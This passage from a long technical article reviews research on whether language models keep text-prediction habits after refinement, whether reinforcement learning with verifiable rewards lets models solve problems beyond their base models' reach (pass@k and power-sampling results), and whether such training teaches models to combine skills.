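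The difference between 37.3 and 34.6 per cent suggests that correct predictions helped a little, at least when the model chose from a list. Che and colleagues also cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes in which training a model to predict the state of the cube increased the gains from later reinforcement learning. Prediction may matter more in a puzzle where one wrong turn spoils a long plan. The audit does show that better task performance is no evidence of better prediction, even when the developer trained the model to predict.

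### The marks that prediction leaves

A system can keep the habits it formed while learning a skill, even after it loses the skill. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) compares language models with the human body, whose basic plan evolved for walking on four legs. People now walk on two, and some of their back pain comes from a spine that evolved to lie parallel to the ground. McCoy and colleagues looked for similar problems in models trained to predict text but now used for other work.

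The tests used tasks in which the likelihood of the text should make no difference. One was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. In rot-13 the shift is 13 places, so "Well" becomes "Jryy". To decode it, the reader counts back 13 places from J, continuing from A to Z, and gets W. In the same way, r gives e and each y gives l. This procedure works for any message, whether or not it makes sense.

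McCoy and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 decoded messages, using sentences with three levels of probability. A likely one was "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" Replacing some words gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", and shuffling the result gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" GPT-4 decoded 51 per cent of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words. Its mistakes tended to make the text more ordinary. In one case, the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", and GPT-4 replaced two of the words with "Annabeth" and "Prophetic".

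They had predicted this from Bayes' rule, which for this task gives

$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{cipher}) \propto P(\text{cipher} \mid \text{answer})\;P(\text{answer})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the coded message, and the second measures how common the answer is in ordinary text. For someone who applies the cipher perfectly, the first factor is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, so the second makes no difference. A network is never that certain. Suppose it gives the right answer a fit of 0.9 and a near miss a fit of 0.01, but the near miss is 200 times as common. The products are then in the ratio 0.9 to 2, and the right answer gets a probability of 31 per cent. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a system trained to predict text should behave as if it carried out this calculation, not that the network actually does so.

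The same pattern appeared in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed a list of words correctly in 97 per cent of cases when the result was a likely sentence and in 53 per cent when it was not. When asked to count letters, it answered 30 both when there were 30 and when there were 29. The number 30 is much more common in text than 29.

The models also did better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. Rot-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, is about 60 times as common on the internet as a shift of two places, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded it much better. Both models scored above 99 per cent on a separate spelling test, so an inability to identify the letters in their tokens is unlikely to explain their worse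 results on the two-place shift.

These claims are about which cases are harder for a model, not which it can't do. A better prompt might raise every score and leave the gaps in place. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already been refined, so the results show that the usual refinements of 2023 had not removed the habit. They don't show whether refinement had weakened it, because McCoy and colleagues did not compare these models with their base models.

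### Reasoning models on the same tests

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, which made it a harder test of the idea. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave an early version several of the same tasks. On the cipher, its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent for the least likely answers to 92 per cent for the most likely, though it was far better than GPT-4 at both ends.

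o1's advantage on common tasks was much smaller. On the original versions, it did about equally well on common and rare variants, but it was so accurate that any difference would have been hard to see. McCoy and colleagues therefore made two tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. On ciphers with less likely answers, it did better with a shift of 13 than 12.

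o1 was right every time when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9 per cent of the time when it used the second letters, but the second-letter task, which is rarer, took far more tokens of hidden reasoning. Unlikely answers also took more tokens. A model may therefore overcome a habit by reasoning for longer, and its accuracy alone would then not show that the habit remained.

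*Strategy-Induct* (2026) develops a way to write better instructions for models and tests it on the shift cipher. The instructions helped most with uncommon shifts, and they also improved weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at its low setting. This suggests that models still had more room to improve on uncommon shifts, but it doesn't separate the effect of how common the shift is from the effect of how probable the answer is.

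*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested whether models follow the grammar of complicated sentences or guess from what usually happens. On hard questions about the most complicated sentences, turning on reasoning raised Claude's accuracy from 18.0 to 58.8 per cent when the events were plausible and from 15.6 to 60.8 per cent when they were not. On the easy questions, accuracy rose by 13.7 points for plausible sentences and 48.9 for implausible ones, so reasoning made Claude much less dependent on plausibility. Gemini and DeepSeek, however, gained more on the plausible sentences, so reasoning does not reliably reduce a model's dependence on plausibility.

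Other researchers changed familiar problems so that the usual answer became wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found that the best of 11 models solved well-known puzzles almost perfectly but did much worse after small changes to the wording, often because they gave the memorised answer to the original puzzle. Prompting the models to think carefully helped, but they still did worse on the changed puzzles. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), two models trained with reinforcement learning scored 74.8 and 64.2 per cent on ordinary problems, but 41.2 and 36.0 per cent on problems that included a rule contradicting what they had memorised.

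In the broadest recent test, Dai and Fan (*A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, 2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a sequence. Half of the models were miscounting by about 50 items, and none counted correctly beyond 627. Once models began to miscount, their wrong answers were often round numbers, much as GPT-4 had given 30 for 29. In 77 models that can run with or without reasoning, turning reasoning on did not change the median counting limit, although it typically used 224 times as many tokens.

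Round numbers are common in text, but people also give them when guessing, so round answers are weaker evidence than the cipher that a model still predicts text. Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers were often exactly 100 too low, and it made the same error when it had to write the number in words. This looks more like a counting error than a preference for a familiar answer.

### Poor predictors with a predictor's habits

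The two sets of findings are compatible because they come from tests of different things. Perplexity measures how closely a model's probabilities match text of every kind, while the cipher test shows what influences a model's answer when it is unsure. Training with rewards can worsen the match by concentrating probability on a few good answers, yet leave the old preference for likely text in place wherever dropping it would not have increased the reward.

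This counts against the claim that refinement makes a model better at predicting text, at least for the RLHF models that Li and colleagues tested. It also counts against the idea that a new training goal erases the effects of the old one. Both findings are consistent with the modest version of the predictor view, in which a refined model is its base with shifted probabilities, although "slightly skewed" is a poor description of a model whose most likely token has an average probability of nearly 0.9.

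Some of the habits that survive refinement are better evidence of prediction than others. A model trained entirely on rewards would also do better on common tasks than rare ones, because any system does better at what it has practised. Higher accuracy when the answer is probable text is stronger evidence, because decoding a shift cipher takes the same steps whether the result is sense or nonsense. Running the cipher test and measuring perplexity at each saved stage of an open model such as Olmo 3 would show whether this effect fades as the model gets worse at predicting text.

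## Whether reinforcement learning reaches solutions the base model cannot

Perplexity doesn't show whether the equation solver has gained any new solutions, because a model can become worse at predicting text and still solve only problems that its base could have solved. The pass@k test measures this more directly by giving the base model many attempts at each problem. The mathematics of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) leads many researchers to expect that at least one attempt will usually succeed.

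### What the reweighting formula predicts

Under the reweighting formula, ideal training with a penalty for moving away from the base model multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 22,000. If the base model's probability of a correct answer is 0.1 per cent, training raises it to about 96 per cent, but a probability of one in a billion rises to only 0.002 per cent.

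Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, argue more generally that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can't extend a base model's capacities. They say that a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer any probability above zero, and that no reward can raise a probability of zero. But the standard formula for turning scores into probabilities never gives a token exactly zero, so by this definition even a network with random parameters has the capacity to prove any theorem that has a written proof.

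A more useful notion is effective support, which Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, defines by whether correct answers are common enough to turn up within a feasible number of samples. Almost anyone can draw enough samples to find an answer with a probability of one in 50, but almost no one can if the probability is one in a billion. Where the boundary falls depends on how many samples are feasible and on the decoding rule. Many experiments sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95 per cent of the probability, which rules out rare tokens altogether.

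The formula is also less relevant to real training than it seems, because many developers drop the penalty. Without it, any policy that always answers correctly earns the maximum reward, however unlikely its answers were under the base model. A very small penalty has nearly the same effect. With $\beta = 0.001$, the ideal policy would solve even the one-in-a-billion problem every time.

In practice, sampling sets the limit, because training can only reward answers that the model writes. In GRPO, the standard RLVR algorithm, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in eight is correct, it scores 2.65 and the others score −0.38. If all eight are wrong, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou,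 2026) calculates how often this happens. If a model solves a problem in 1 per cent of attempts, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer. If it solves the problem in 0.2 per cent of attempts, the proportion rises to 98 per cent.

### Counting what a model can solve in many attempts

Pass@k is the usual measure of effective support. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ in each attempt, the chance of at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts is

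$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A 1 per cent chance per attempt gives a 92 per cent chance of at least one success in 256 attempts.

Which of two models has the higher pass@k, averaged over a set of problems, can depend on $k$. A model that always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50 per cent at every $k$. A model that solves every problem in 10 per cent of attempts scores 10 per cent at $k = 1$ but 99.9 per cent at $k = 64$. If RLVR only makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve, the trained model should lead at small $k$ and lose that lead as $k$ grows. If RLVR adds new solutions, some of the lead should remain.

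### The crossing curves

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on a wide range of open models. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They compared each with a version that another team had trained by RLVR without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. The six test sets ranged from the grade-school problems of GSM8K to AIME 2024, a hard American school competition. They also tested two models with especially high AIME scores, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, as well as models for writing code and for solving mathematical problems with pictures. The code and picture models had already been fine-tuned before RLVR, so the baseline for each was the fine-tuned model it started from.

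RLVR models repeatedly did better on a single attempt, by nearly 30 points for the strong AIME models, but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematical and scientific problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k = 128$ attempts. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RLVR version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In one stretch of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RLVR version 20, including one that the starting model had missed.

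Yue and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it throughout training. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Unseen problems, 1 attempt | Unseen problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
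| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

With 256 attempts per problem, the GRPO-trained model solves slightly fewer problems than the base model early in training, and the gap grows as training continues. Results from other algorithms also suggest that the two are nearly tied early on. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three ended slightly ahead of the base model on the unseen problems at 256 attempts. All six ended ahead on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 0.2 to 1.2 points, so it is too strong to claim that base models always do better at large $k$. These results suggest that training hardly changed which problems the model could solve at all, although longer training with GRPO began to reduce the number.

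Models trained with RLVR also fell far short of solving in one attempt all the problems the base model could solve in many. No algorithm solved more than about 28 per cent of the unseen problems in one attempt, although the base model solved 69 per cent of them when given 256 attempts at each.

To check whether the base model reached these answers by real reasoning, Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, those with a success rate below 5 per cent. On GSM8K, the base model had written at least one valid chain of thought for 24 of the 25 such problems, and the RLVR model had done so for 23 of 25. On a subset of AIME that excluded easily guessed problems, the base model had done so for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RLVR model for 4 of 6.

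They also measured how well the base model predicts the RLVR model's writing. On two AIME problems, its perplexity on the RLVR model's answers matched the lower part of the range for its own answers, so they are typical of what the base model writes. This is weaker evidence, because it covers only two problems and because perplexity is an average over tokens, which can hide a few very unlikely ones. If the base model gives ten decisive tokens in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 1 per cent each, and every other token 95 per cent, the perplexity is only 1.10, but the chance that it picks all ten is one in a hundred billion billion.

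#### Why training loses solutions

According to the reweighting formula, training raises the probability of a correct answer on every problem where that probability is above zero, so pass@k should improve at every $k$, not fall. Zhou attributes the loss to finite sampling. A rarely solved problem contributes nothing to training when every answer in its sampled group is wrong, while updates from easier problems still change the same parameters and make the model's answers less varied. The rare correct answer may then become too rare to find before training has ever rewarded it.

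If that is right, the losses should be concentrated on problems that the base model has a small but not negligible chance of solving, and Zhou found this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. He then changed the training to keep the model close to its base on problems that the base had failed in all of eight attempts, and trained as usual on the rest. The resulting model beat one trained with ordinary GRPO, both on single attempts and at large $k$. The usual training method therefore seems to be partly responsible for the narrowing. But the change only preserves solutions the base model already had, and Zhou doesn't claim that it finds new ones.

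The RLVR model's answers are less varied than the base model's, but this does not fully explain why it falls behind at large $k$. When Yue and colleagues sampled from it more randomly, until its output was as varied as the base model's, it did slightly better but still fell behind.

#### Distillation as a contrast

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, a much larger model. The distilled model solved clearly more problems than the base model at every $k$ they tested. The teacher's text contains solutions that the student would almost never have written, and ordinary next-token training raises their probability directly, without the student having to generate them first.

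In these experiments, SFT on a teacher's answers widened the range of problems the model could solve, while RLVR didn't. One might expect the opposite, since SFT keeps the pretraining loss and RLVR replaces it with a reward. A search for abilities added by refinement should therefore include the stages that keep the pretraining loss. The comparison doesn't show where the teacher's solutions came from, though. The teacher, DeepSeek R1, had more pretraining than the student and had also gone through reinforcement learning, so either could have produced them.

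### Getting similar gains without training

If RLVR only shifts probability towards answers the base model already favours, a better way of sampling from the base model should have much the same effect. Karan and Du tried such a method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (October 2025), without further training, a reward or a checking program.

Their method draws answers from what they call the power distribution, which gives each whole answer $x$ a probability proportional to $p(x)^\alpha$, where $p(x)$ is its probability under the base model and $\alpha$ is greater than 1. At $\alpha = 4$, which worked best for them on reasoning tasks, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

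Lowering the temperature, a common decoding setting, also raises probabilities to a power, but it does so one token at a time instead of for the whole solution. Suppose a model can begin a solution with "Subtract" or "Divide". "Subtract" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to one solution. "Divide" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to two solutions with probabilities of 0.3 each. At low temperature, the two words have weights of $0.4^4$ and $0.6^4$, so the model chooses "Subtract" only 16 per cent of the time. Under the power distribution, the weights are $0.4^4$ and $0.3^4 + 0.3^4$, so it chooses "Subtract" 61 per cent of the time. The power distribution favours a first step that leads to one very likely solution over a step that is likely only because many less likely solutions begin with it.

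Computing the power distribution exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. Their program has the model write 192 tokens, then picks a random point in the text so far and has the model rewrite everything after it. It chooses which version to keep partly at random, with a bias towards the one that is more likely under the base model. After ten rounds, it moves on to the next 192 tokens.

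The table gives single-answer scores, in per cent, for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The reinforcement learning used GRPO on mathematics problems only.

| Method | MATH500 (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

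Power sampling achieved 87 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning on mathematics, and lowering the temperature alone achieved two thirds. Power sampling did better than reinforcement learning on code, which the training had not covered. It also avoided the loss of variety, solving more problems than the GRPO model whenever both had more than one attempt and matching the base model at large $k$. The results were much the same with the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. A third model, Phi-3.5-mini, is a poor comparison because GRPO barely improved its mathematics and lowered its code score from 21.3 to 13.4.

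For this kind of test, most of what RLVR adds is available from the base model's own probabilities. Power sampling avoids the extra training, but Karan and Du estimate that it generates almost nine times as many tokens per answer. The general Qwen2.5 model also already solved 96 per cent of MATH500 within 256 attempts, so the result can't show how power sampling would do on problems that the base model practically never solves.

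### Lucky guesses

Every answer in the AIME competition is a whole number from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a 64 per cent chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues allowed. A base model can do better still by narrowing the range, without solving the problem, so pass@k at large $k$ may overstate its ability.

Their check of the reasoning was meant to deal with this, but one of the solutions they print as correct shows how hard reasoning is to judge. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items, and the base model correctly answers 73. Its final equation is sound, but it adds up the items as 1,924 instead of 2,024 and the amount to subtract as 805 instead of 905, and the two errors cancel. Depending on how strict the reader is, this is either a valid method with careless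 arithmetic or a lucky answer.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, propose counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. They applied this stricter measure to DAPO-Qwen-32B, which was trained with RLVR, and its base model, using an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to judge the reasoning. DAPO-Qwen-32B now stayed ahead of its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024.

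They also explain how a reward that checks only the final answer can improve the reasoning. If valid reasoning leads to the right answer more often than invalid reasoning does, it earns more reward on average, so GRPO makes it more likely. Suppose a model reasons validly 20 per cent of the time, and valid reasoning gives the right answer in 90 per cent of cases and invalid reasoning in 10 per cent. In a large group, the average score is then about 1.46 for valid attempts and −0.36 for invalid ones. This is a good argument that RLVR makes valid reasoning more frequent, but it doesn't suggest that valid reasoning appears where there was none, because a model that never reasons validly about a problem has no valid attempt to reward.

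The stricter measure weakens the AIME results, but how much depends on how reliable the judge is. The judge is a model that learned from DeepSeek R1's reasoning, and it might mark down a base model's terse or untidy working for its style, although Wen and colleagues report that manual checks supported its verdicts. Code is a cleaner test because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues found the same crossing on coding problems, but Wen and colleagues cite another team whose RLVR model kept its lead on a newer set of them. The evidence is therefore mixed even when lucky guesses are largely ruled out.

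### When a rare success becomes a reliable one

Even if the base model's rare successes are real, raising a success rate from one in a thousand to near certainty may count as a new ability. A user who has a program to check answers can let the base model try a thousand times and keep the answer that passes, but without one the user has no way to tell which answer is right. Yue and colleagues say they use pass@k to find the limits of a model's reasoning, not to measure its practical use.

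For a single short problem, as with the equation solver, the answer depends mostly on what "ability" means. The question matters more for longer tasks, because making short steps reliable can make a long task feasible for the first time. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right half of the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99 per cent, the model completes the task 82 per cent of the time. Each step was well within the base model's effective support, but the complete task was outside it for most sampling budgets.

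### Starting from earlier checkpoints

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, question whether the narrowing comes from reinforcement learning. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved copies along the way and applied RLVR directly to those copies. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RLVR raised the model's single-attempt score on GSM8K from about 2 to about 18 per cent and also substantially raised its score at 32 attempts. When they first fine-tuned a copy on worked solutions, the single-attempt score still improved during RLVR, but the score at 32 attempts fell slightly.

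Bansal and colleagues suggest that SFT on the same questions has already exposed the model to the solutions, so reinforcement learning does little more than concentrate the model's answers on some of them. That can't be the full explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied RLVR to base models without SFT in their mathematics experiments and still saw the curves cross. Mid-training may explain the difference, by making a published "base" model more like Bansal and colleagues' fine-tuned copies than like their early checkpoints. Or 32 attempts may be too few to show a crossing, since many of the crossings that Yue and colleagues found came after more attempts than that.

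The gains have other limits. RLVR failed to improve the model in some runs from the earliest checkpoints, and Bansal and colleagues report the scores of the runs that worked. On harder competition problems, direct RLVR did worse relative to SFT. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining raised the gain from RLVR much more than enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters did. When SFT used all of the roughly 23 solutions available for each problem, it beat RLVR at 8 and 32 attempts. This agrees with the results on distillation, where models also gained new solutions more easily from text that contained them.

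Qu suggests that the results conflict because the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the starting model can already reach. When complete solutions are fairly common, training makes them reliable and pass@k at large $k$ hardly changes. When they are rare but training still samples some, both reliability and pass@k at large $k$ can rise, but when training samples none, neither does.

Qu tested this on three small models with an artificial task of editing strings of digits. Before reinforcement learning, Gemma-3-1B failed all 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. Afterwards, it solved them in 48 per cent of attempts, averaged over three runs. The other two models also started at zero and stayed there. According to the training logs, Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, a difference from the other models that the test did not detect.

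Those six problems expose a gap in the reweighting argument. The formula treats each problem separately, but a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so a reward on one problem can make solutions to others likely even if the model had never solved them in thousands of attempts. The same sharing caused Zhou's lost solutions, because rewards on some problems made solutions to others less likely. It is a separate question whether gains like Gemma's come from combining skills the model already had, and answering it requires experiments that withhold the combinations.

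### From small open models to the largest ones

These experiments used models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues note that most RLVR research stops at that size because of the cost. The training runs were also short. The longest in Yue and colleagues' own experiments lasted 450 steps, and they leave open whether much more training could take a model beyond what its base model can do.

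The basic constraint should hold for models of any size, because training cannot reward an answer the model never writes. But the boundary can move, since a stronger base model solves more problems at least occasionally, and making more attempts per problem during training turns up rarer successes. When Yue and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem during training from 8 to 32, the trained model did better at large $k$, but still worse than its base model.

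Repeated rounds of training could go further. If the correct answer again starts with a probability of one in a billion, and the developer makes the trained model the new reference after each round of ideal training with $\beta = 0.1$, the probability rises to 0.002 per cent after one round, 33 per cent after two and almost 100 per cent after three. Real training can't follow this path unless the model writes the answer early on, or learns something from other problems that makes the answer more likely. But the example shows that being "bounded by the base model" in one round doesn't imply a fixed bound over many rounds.

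Developers of the largest models also combine the methods these experiments study separately, as they did for DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Many developers now train models to use tools over many steps, which Yue and colleagues suggest as a way past the limits they found. When a model runs a program and reads the error message, it can use information it did not have to produce itself. A fair comparison would have to give the base model the same tools.

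These results therefore make it reasonable to expect, by default, that most of the gain from short RLVR runs on mathematics and code is in reliability. They don't establish a limit on what frontier training can achieve. Testing for such a limit directly would require a large base model, the same model after a long reinforcement learning run, and hard problems whose answers can't be guessed. Most companies don't release both models, but DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and its base model, so outside researchers could make the comparison if they could pay to generate hundreds of long answers to every problem.

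## Whether training can build new skills from old ones

When reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model practically never solved, the model may have combined skills it already had. This is hard to check with a published model because most companies keep their pretraining text secret, and even an open collection runs to trillions of tokens. A model that learns to solve equations with nested square roots may have seen thousands of them in pretraining or none. Researchers therefore invent skills that a model can't have seen before, teach them one at a time and hold back the combinations.

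### Rewarding pairs of invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated adjacent letters, turning "tiheass" into "tiheas". Another removes vowels, so applying it to "tiheas" gives "ths". The operations are ordinary, but the functions have meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model can't guess from the name what a function does.

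They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which Meta had already refined. In the first stage, they gave the model the code of a single function, had it work out the result for a random string and kept the correct answers. They then permanently removed the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to learn what each function name stood for.

The second stage was reinforcement learning on problems that gave only the functions' names, as in func_2(func_16(x)). The model earned a reward if its final string was correct, and it saw no worked solutions to nested problems. One copy of the model practised on single functions, another on pairs and a third on a mixture. The team used one group of functions in this stage and tested the models on combinations of the others, which the models had seen only one at a time.

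Training on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90 per cent, but accuracy stayed below 25 per cent on two nested functions and near zero on deeper nesting. When training included problems with two nested functions, accuracy rose from 5 to around 30 per cent on three nested functions and from 1 to 15 per cent on four, although no training problem nested more than two.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the pass@k test. On problems with one or two functions, the starting model caught up as attempts increased, much as in Yue and colleagues' experiments. With five functions, the trained model's lead grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Yuan's team suspects that Yue's team saw no such gain because its base models could already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, so they could mostly earn reward without learning anything new. That can't be the whole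 explanation, because in Yue's own training run the base model failed about a third of the training problems in 256 attempts, and reinforcement learning didn't reduce that share.

The trained model also made different mistakes. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the model's answers to three-function problems. Before the second stage, the model ignored the nesting in more than half of its answers, for example by analysing only one of the functions, and in over 35 per cent it got wrong how the functions fitted together. After practice on pairs, it never ignored the nesting, and its most common error was carrying out a single function incorrectly.

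#### The same pairs without reinforcement learning

For comparison, the team trained another copy of the model on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning. In this method, the model attempts the problems, the researchers discard the wrong answers, and the model does ordinary next-token training on the correct ones. Repeating this several times brought accuracy to only 15 per cent on pairs and never above 2.6 per cent on three functions. Reinforcement learning reached 64 per cent on pairs and 27 per cent on three functions.

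This is some evidence against Shanahan's claim that reinforcement learning is equivalent to training on more text. It isn't decisive, because the examples came from a model that was still poor at the task rather than from the finished, reinforcement-trained one. Some of the weaker model's correct answers may have been lucky or muddled.

#### Transfer to a number puzzle

Yuan and colleagues then tested the models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 95, 14 and 18 can reach 99 with 95 + 18 − 14. They fine-tuned a model on the basic skills of both Countdown and the string task, then applied reinforcement learning to the string task alone.

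Before the reinforcement learning, this model solved about 17 per cent of the three-number puzzles. Practice on single string functions raised that to about 20 per cent, and practice that included pairs of functions raised it to 35 per cent. With four numbers, the model that had practised on pairs solved about 6 per cent and the others almost none. A model that had learned to combine string functions but had no fine-tuning on Countdown failed completely. Practice on pairs therefore taught the model something general enough to help with arithmetic, but it couldn't replace the basic skills of the new task.

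### When training doesn't produce the combination

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, got a different result with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a much smaller model. Their task was arithmetic that wraps around at 11, as a clock does at 12, with every number replaced by an arbitrary symbol. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

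A model can solve either kind of problem by working forwards or backwards. Working forwards means applying the operations in order, which is simple if the starting number is known but otherwise requires building an equation in $x$. Working backwards means undoing the operations from last to first, which suits problems with an unknown start. The team fine-tuned some models on one method and some on both, using problems of two to five steps, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of six to nine steps. The table gives percentage accuracy on the longer problems before and after reinforcement learning.

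| Method taught beforehand | Finding the result | Finding the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards only | 97.1 → 99.3 | 10.7 → 11.0 |
| Backwards only | 11.9 → 11.6 | 38.9 → 96.0 |
| Both, chosen at random | 64.3 → 97.1 | 27.1 → 94.1 |

The models that knew only one method got better at using it, or were already nearly perfect, but made no progress on the problems it didn't suit. None of them came up with the other method, even though working backwards only requires reversing familiar operations. The models that knew both methods soon learned which to use for each problem.

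Krishnamurthy and colleagues chained several of these problems, so that the answer to one became an input to the next, and used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. If the earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part chains, accuracy on the longer ones rose substantially. Without them, it didn't rise at all, although the model could solve the separate parts. They acknowledge the tension with Yuan's finding and conclude that, in their setting, reinforcement learning extends the ability to combine skills but doesn't create it.

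The two experiments differ in several ways that might explain this. Yuan's team used a model about five times as large, 50,000 training problems instead of 1,024, and no penalty for moving away from the reference model. The most likely cause, though, is that Yuan's team began reinforcement learning with two-part chains, which the starting model could often solve given many attempts. Krishnamurthy's team began with chains of at least three parts. If the model never completed one, every answer in a group earned zero and training had nothing to reinforce. Repeating Krishnamurthy's experiment with two-part chains in the reinforcement learning would test this.

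#### Combinations that need more than a sequence

Applying one function to the output of another is about the simplest way to combine two skills. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test, with combinations that require a synthesis of methods, drawn from 40 types of program-generated, competition-style mathematics problem. In one, a model trains separately on finding the highest common factor of two whole numbers and on finding the roots of polynomials. The test then asks for the highest common factor of $x^5+x^3-x^2-1$ and $x^4-3x^2-4$, which is $x^2+1$. To solve it, the model has to treat polynomials like whole numbers, as products of factors that they can share, because running one method after the other doesn't give the answer.

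Sun and colleagues also tested whether models could drop a familiar method for a better one. In the training problems, a model counts the words it can spell with a few letters by going through the cases, for instance words with one c, then two, then three. The test problem asks how many words of length $n$ it can spell with three different letters if it has $n-1$ copies of each. Going through cases is impractical for a general $n$. It is quicker to take all $3^n$ possible words and subtract the three that use only one letter, which gives $3^n-3$.

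After reinforcement learning, models from the Qwen family did notably better on harder versions of the problems they had practised. They improved only a little on problems that combined skills, and their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. Yuan and colleagues reply that Sun's team trained the models only on separate skills, so nothing rewarded them for combining skills. Yuan's own model that practised only on single functions failed in the same way, which supports their explanation for the combination problems. The reply doesn't explain the failure on the word-counting problem, where the model lacks the method of counting everything and subtracting, or at least never uses it.

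### Practising the parts or the whole

He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of practice directly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Their problems involved operations on data structures, which are ways of organizing information in a program. A single-skill problem might ask the model to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might then ask it to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model must track the list through every step, but the reward depends only on the final list.

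One copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct was trained only on single operations and another only on combined tasks, for the same number of training steps. The first improved on single operations, but this carried over poorly to combined tasks. The second improved on combined tasks and did about as well as the first on single operations. Two other models, from the Olmo and Llama families, showed the same pattern. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because each combined problem contains several operations and so the second copy trained on more operations per step. But the gap was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. Every model was almost perfect on the single operations in those tasks, so more training on them could hardly have helped.

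He and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions written by a program, which avoids the weak examples in Yuan's rejection fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did well on problems of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, while the reinforcement-trained model's performance dropped less. Training on combined tasks helped only modestly when a problem needed a skill the model hadn't practised, such as storing points in several dimensions. In a small trial with software tools, practice on requests that needed one tool call again carried over poorly to those that needed several.

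#### Why skill at the parts may not carry over

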